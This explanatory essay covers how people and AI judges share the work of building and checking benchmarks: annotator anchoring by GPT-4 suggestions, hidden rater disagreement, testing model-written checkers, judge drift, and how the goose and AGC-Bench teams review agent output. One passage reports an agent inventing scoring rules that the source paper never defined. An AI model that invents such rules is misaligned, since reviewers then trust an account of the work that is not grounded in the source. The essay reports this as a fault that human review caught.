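Labelling an anchor takes skilled people a long time, so one option is to have a model suggest labels and ask people to correct them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how such suggestions affect the labels. They hired 410 annotators to label quotes from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York. Some worked alone and others saw suggestions from a model.

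Without suggestions, the majority of annotators agreed with only 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, they agreed with 81% to 87%, depending on how the labels appeared on the screen. The same GPT-4 model had an average F1 score of 0.47 when graded against the unassisted labels and 0.79 when graded against the assisted ones.

GPT-4's suggestions may have pointed out some correct labels that people would have missed, since the task is subjective and the annotators were not specialists. But labels used to check a judge have to be independent of it, and people made these labels while looking at the judge's answers. Annotators also took longer with the suggestions, between 66 and 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 without them, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

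Independent labels can still mislead if an average hides disagreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that when human raters disagree, combining their labels often makes model judges appear to match or surpass people. Suppose three raters give a summary 1, 3 and 5. The average is 3, so a judge that gives everything a 3 matches it exactly, while two of the raters are two points away from it. Keeping each rater's labels separate requires no extra labeling and shows where people have no common standard for a judge to match.

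### Approving evaluators and retiring benchmarks

Running a new evaluator on work known to be correct is one of the easiest checks a person can do before it scores anything. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a study of model-written checkers for coding problems, found that this test separates checkers that wrongly reject at most 5% of correct solutions from ones that reject 58% to 92%. The correct solutions need to differ from one another, because a checker can accept the most obvious solution and reject an equally good one. The person also needs work known to be bad, since a checker that accepts everything would pass the first test.

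Approval of a judge can go out of date, because the judge's behaviour may change later. *Who Drifted* (2026) considers how to tell whether a falling score comes from the system or from its judge. Its method has a cheap judge score everything, sends a share of the outputs to a more expensive evaluator, and keeps rescoring anchor items. This costs about 64% as much as using the expensive evaluator throughout. A version that costs 21% as much misses most declines in the system. Monitoring a judge properly can therefore use up much of the saving from choosing a cheap one.

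Makers can also repair a faulty benchmark instead of retiring it. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) used agents to flag suspect tasks in hardware design benchmarks, and engineers verified each one. About 10% of the tasks were ambiguous. *HLE-Verified* confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, revised another 1,143, and marked the remaining 689 as uncertain. More than a quarter of the exam remained unresolved after a systematic effort, which is a strong case for reporting scores on the other questions separately.

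A saturated test can still be worth keeping. Burnham argued in the podcast that even a benchmark saturated on release shows something definite about what models can do. Deciding whether to retire a test is harder when its scores are still spread out but its subject no longer matters, because nothing in the scores will prompt anyone to drop it.

### How two teams divide the work

*Self-improving agents still need humans* (2026) describes how the team behind goose, a coding agent, uses Terminal-Bench to improve it. The team runs the benchmark, then goose compares the records of two attempts at the same task, one where an agent program succeeded and one where another failed, and explains the difference in concrete terms. A person then looks at several of these explanations, decides what general lesson they share, and asks goose to make that broader change to itself. The team expects that without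 this step, an agent might just write separate instructions for every task.

The team made two fixes as a result. In some runs, goose had kept exploring after it had enough information to finish, until it ran out of turns. The program now gives the model a count of the turns it has used, which should also help in ordinary conversations. In another task, goose was analysing an image with a programming library instead of looking at it. The team found that they had accidentally deleted the tool for opening image files, and restored it.

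The second fault was an ordinary bug, which an agent might have fixed without help. The first needed more judgement, because someone had to see that running out of turns in a test was also a problem for users. The post doesn't include a run in which goose chose its own lessons, so we can't tell how much the human step adds. The comparison also requires at least one agent to succeed, so it provides no information about tasks they all fail.

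The team normally runs these tests with Anthropic's Sonnet instead of the strongest model available, because it wants enough failures to learn from. This is one way to use a benchmark without making its score the goal.

The Epoch AI interview suggests a similar division of work. For a benchmark of chess puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code, while Burnham looked at the puzzles and told the model what was missing. Many mathematicians can contribute at once to the benchmark of unsolved mathematics problems, but Burnham reviews every problem, which limits the pace.

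A large gain in coding speed can lead to only the modest overall speed-up that Adamczewski guessed, because choosing and reviewing tasks also takes time. Suppose a benchmark takes 60 hours of programming and 40 hours of choosing and reviewing tasks. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 46, a speed-up of about 2.2. Even instant programming would raise the speed-up only to 2.5. Further gains would have to come from less review or from better suggestions, so that people reject fewer of them. Adamczewski noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggested more suitable programs than earlier models. Burnham guessed that someone would be able to get a benchmark in a given field just by asking an AI within six months to three years, probably towards the longer end.

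Agents can also make review quicker. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), agents did most of the work of converting existing creativity benchmarks to a common format, and a person reviewed each one before the team accepted it. The most common fault was that the agent invented a scoring rule when the original paper had not defined the scoring precisely. The team now requires the agent to cite a file or a section of the paper for every scoring function. A reviewer can look up a citation in a minute and then judge the scoring against the source, rather than rely on the agent's explanation.

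### The case for fewer checks

Some benchmark designers would avoid most of this human work. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, drafted in 2022, advises designing benchmarks that need no human input or updates once they exist. Human grading is expensive, and frequent changes make scores from different years hard to compare. The guide also argues that relying on people to judge performance suggests the makers lack a clear idea of what good performance is.

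This is good advice for arithmetic or code with exact checks. For medical advice or research ideas, criteria drift suggests that even experienced makers won't fully know what good performance looks like when they start, so freezing the test would lock in their first draft. Makers can get most of the benefit of stability by freezing each version, saving changes to the criteria for the next one, and running a few older models on both.

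There is also evidence that human checking can make results worse. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested people and a model on judging whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters, so replacing the model's judgments with people's would have added errors.

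On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing those people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. Showing them the model's verdict and confidence made them rely on the model too much. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the gain from dividing the work might be a little smaller on new ones. As raters improved with practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful.

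This approach concentrates human effort on 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, but the reported figures imply that these contained only about 111 of the model's roughly 236 errors. The rest, more than half, were in cases where the model was confident, which people never saw. Checking a small random sample of the confident cases would at least show how common such mistakes are.

The right amount of checking also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an expert needs ten minutes per item, reading 150 items takes 25 hours and reading 456 takes 76. That is hard to justify for a test that cost $60 to generate and that one team will use for a month. The team could instead spend an afternoon grading 20 real answers and trying the scorer on known good and bad work, and read more only if the results look odd. For a benchmark that helps a regulator decide which models pose systemic risk,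 76 hours is a small amount of work. The regulator should also have people compare the test with real incidents, because reading the items cannot reveal that the test measures the wrong thing.
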